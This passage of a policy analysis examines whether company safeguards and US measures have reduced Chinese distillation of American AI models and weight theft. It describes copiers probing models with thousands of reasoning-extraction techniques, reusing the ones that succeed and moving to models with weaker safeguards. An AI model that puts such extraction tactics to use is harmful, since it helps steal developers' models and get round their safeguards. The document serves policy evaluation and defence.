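- Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for requests that its most accurate safeguards block, so failed attempts cost the copier money.

If a defence removes a fraction $r$ of the text that each query yields, the copier needs this many times as many queries to collect the same amount:

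$$\frac{1}{1-r}$$

A 90 per cent cut means 10 times as many queries, and a 99 per cent cut means 100 times as many. Alibaba would have needed 1.5 billion or 15 billion exchanges instead of 151 million. Even at its peak rate of 3 million a day, that would take about 500 days or almost 14 years.

That calculation assumes that each query yields less, but Anthropic reported a fall in the total harvested, which would also shrink if copiers gave up or moved to another company's model. The figure also covers only the harvesting that Anthropic can detect or estimate. If half of all harvesting fell outside that figure and continued unchanged, a 99 per cent fall in the other half would cut the true total by only about 50 per cent.

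Even if the amount of stolen reasoning really fell by 99 per cent, a copied model would not be 99 per cent worse. 许 reports a test in which Anthropic trained student models on Claude Opus 4.8's output. A student trained on the full reasoning solved 80.4 per cent of the SWE-bench Verified programming tasks, while one trained on summaries solved 71.8 per cent. The second student failed on over 40 per cent more tasks, so hiding the reasoning clearly helps. But without the student's score before training, nobody can say how much of the benefit of copying remained.

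OpenAI has reported similar progress. Its *Combatting adversarial distillation* (20 November) separates how well a model resists extraction from how well the company detects and stops campaigns, two things that Anthropic's figure combines. On resistance, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that in an internal test, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent against its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

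Even if only one in 500 attempts succeeds, copiers can test many techniques and reuse the ones that work. Anthropic describes a Chinese developer that sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting its reasoning. Most failed, but the developer used the successful ones in a larger campaign. If one in 500 of those 12,000 techniques had worked, the developer would have had 24 to use. How quickly a company blocks a successful technique therefore matters at least as much as the average success rate.

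Researchers also disagree about how well hiding a model's reasoning protects it. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that some defences look effective only because testers stop before the copier has trained its student further by trial and error. O'Shei reports that OpenAI's own test included a light round of such training, and that students given the exact reasoning still did better than those given summaries. A copier with far more computing power than OpenAI used might narrow that difference.

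Defences have downsides, which any measure of success should include. Anthropic said it had given up "meaningful" revenue by turning away distillers' paid traffic, which ran to trillions of tokens, according to 许. O'Shei objects that customers pay for reasoning tokens and need to read them, because they are often the first sign that an AI agent is going wrong.

The same companies also supply both the baseline and the result. Anthropic had a reason to show that the problem was large when it asked for coordinated action in February, and a reason to show that its defences worked when it urged competitors to adopt similar ones in October. Both sets of figures may be right, but no independent body appears to have checked them.

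### Delays at Z.AI and Moonshot

The best evidence that copying has become slower comes from a Reuters report of 26 November, carried by The Business Times. Anonymous sources told Reuters about delays at two Chinese developers. Some delays had already happened and others were forecast, and their causes differed.

Z.AI missed its November date for GLM-5.5, a delay that one source blamed partly on better safeguards against distillation. The company still hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, but the same source said the new American rule on remote access to chips could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

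The rule took effect on 19 November, so it can hardly explain why a model due that month was still in training. If the source is right, company defences contributed to the first delay, and the chip rule may cause a second. The model's size could also be a reason. GLM-5.5 has roughly 3 trillion parameters (another word for weights), four times as many as the model behind Z.AI's previous releases, and engineers often run into trouble when they scale up that much.

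Moonshot's delay is so far only a forecast. The company usually leaves about six months between major releases and expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power overseas. The delay would be an effect of the chip rule, and it depends on how strictly the US government enforces the rule and whether Moonshot finds other chips.

Release dates are a rough measure. On 23 November, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, an improved version of an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company said a new design let the model match others three or four times as large. A count of Z.AI's releases that month would have shown no slowdown.

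### Why the gap between models is a poor measure

The gap between Chinese and American models is an imperfect measure of theft. On 3 December, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models on sale, and that Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about six months behind. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the gap between open and closed models in cybersecurity was six to seven months.

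These figures are weak evidence about copying. Moonshot leads Amazon despite having far worse access to chips, which could be because its engineers are excellent or because distillation helps a great deal. When Anthropic made its accusations in February, Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* treated the size of that benefit as the core question, and there is still no reliable public estimate of it.

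The gap also changes for reasons unrelated to theft. It will widen if an American company releases a much better model, even if copiers collect as much as before, and it will narrow if American progress slows. CNAS (2026) argues that Chinese developers keep the gains from each generation of American models they distil, so the gap might stay narrow for some time after the copying stopped. If a state stole a model's weights and used them in secret, the gap would not change.

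Comparing the gaps in different abilities would be more informative. Anthropic says that Z.AI tried to distil the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's Fable model but gave up because of the model's safeguards. If such defences work, Chinese models should fall further behind in the protected skills than in others. The estimated gap in cybersecurity is larger than Raschka's figure for the general gap, but the two estimates use different methods and dates, so comparing them can't show whether the defences work. To find out, a single group would have to measure both gaps in the same way, before and after the defences changed.

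### What credit the government can claim

The White House issued NSTM-4 on 23 April 2026, and the largest distillation campaign Anthropic has measured, Alibaba's, followed from May to July. The memorandum did not stop that campaign, though it may have discouraged other copiers.

The reported fall came after Anthropic changed its own product by restricting new accounts from the end of August. The NSA, CISA and the FBI published their advisory on distillation about a week later, so it cannot have prompted the restriction. Agencies may have privately given Anthropic useful intelligence before then, but neither side has said so, and in its account of its February investigation Anthropic credits only its own analysis and help from industry partners.

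The White House may also have influenced companies indirectly by publicly treating distillation as a national security threat. Anthropic acknowledged that commercial incentives often favour doing nothing, because defences are expensive and distillers are paying customers. The White House's stance plausibly makes it harder for companies to keep accepting distillers' money, especially if they depend on the government's goodwill. But Anthropic was already building defences in February, two months before the memorandum.

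The government can more plausibly take credit for any delays the chip rule causes, since no company could have imposed them. But the rule limits all training by the companies it affects, including training that involves no copying. If Moonshot releases fewer models in 2027, that will show that chip restrictions slow developers down, but not necessarily that Moonshot has copied less. Similar caution applies to the 2015 promise on hacking, because Chinese intrusions had begun to fall more than a year before it.

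It is also harder to credit companies with reducing theft when copiers may have moved to other models. After Z.AI gave up on Fable, its staff switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's leading model because they thought the safeguards were weaker. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an attempt to extract its models' reasoning that began in the first week of July. It doesn't establish that these copiers had come from Claude, but copiers can clearly choose among targets.

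Suppose copiers take 100 units of text a month from one developer and 20 from another. The first developer strengthens its defences, and its losses fall to 10. If the copiers respond by increasing what they take from the second developer to 60, the total falls from 120 to 70. The first developer can truthfully report a 90 per cent cut, even though total theft has fallen by only about 42 per cent.

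A government is better placed than any single company to reduce the displacement of copying from one company to another, because it can bring all the developers and cloud platforms together. A fall in copying across the industry would therefore be better evidence that NSTM-4's promise on coordination is being kept than any one company's success.

### Weight theft

No public counts of weight theft are comparable to Anthropic's counts. No theft of a frontier model's weights had been publicly confirmed before the pledges of 2026, so the number of confirmed thefts could not fall after them. There is no public count of attempts either, so nobody can say whether NSPM-11 or any other pledge has made weight theft less common.

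If developers close off distillation, weight theft could become more attractive. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public cannot use. A rival that wants those models' abilities has to steal the weights or the know-how, or develop the abilities itself. A government that measured only distillation might therefore report progress while the more serious threat of weight theft grew.

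Without a count of thefts, break-in tests are the best substitute. A government could hire specialists to attack several developers each year under the same conditions, and record how far they got and how long the developers took to notice. Developers could also plant decoy files that look like model weights and trigger an alarm when copied. Both methods measure how hard theft would be rather than how often it happens, but their results do not depend on catching a thief.

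Mandatory reports would also help. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must tell the Commission's AI Office about serious breaches, and the office could publish a yearly total without naming anyone. A rise in the first few years might mean that companies had started to notice thefts they used to miss.

### Data that would settle the matter

The most useful data on distillation would come from a regular copying test. Every three months, an independent laboratory, perhaps the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, could try to distil each leading American model on a fixed budget. It would use the same student model each time and publish how much the student improved. If the improvement shrank, copying would have become harder, regardless of what the companies' detection systems had recorded. The laboratory would need to keep its methods private, and developers would have to agree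 not to give its accounts special treatment.

Developers and cloud platforms could also count campaigns in the same way. They would need to agree on what counts as an exchange, report each campaign's start and end dates, and separate attempts from text taken. An agency could combine the figures, so that a copier moving from one company to another would not be mistaken for a decline in theft.

Prices are another check, because anyone can record what resellers on Chinese websites charge for access to American models. Prices should rise if new defences or sanctions make accounts harder to obtain. They would also rise if demand grew, so an investigator would have to track sales as well.

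The government and the companies act at different times, so an investigator could use the timing of a decline in copying to separate their effects. If copying falls only at companies that have just changed their defences, those changes deserve most of the credit. Suppose the Commerce Department put Moonshot on the Entity List, and other Chinese developers then copied less from every American company, including those that had not changed their defences. That would be good evidence that the threat of punishment works, but no such case exists yet.
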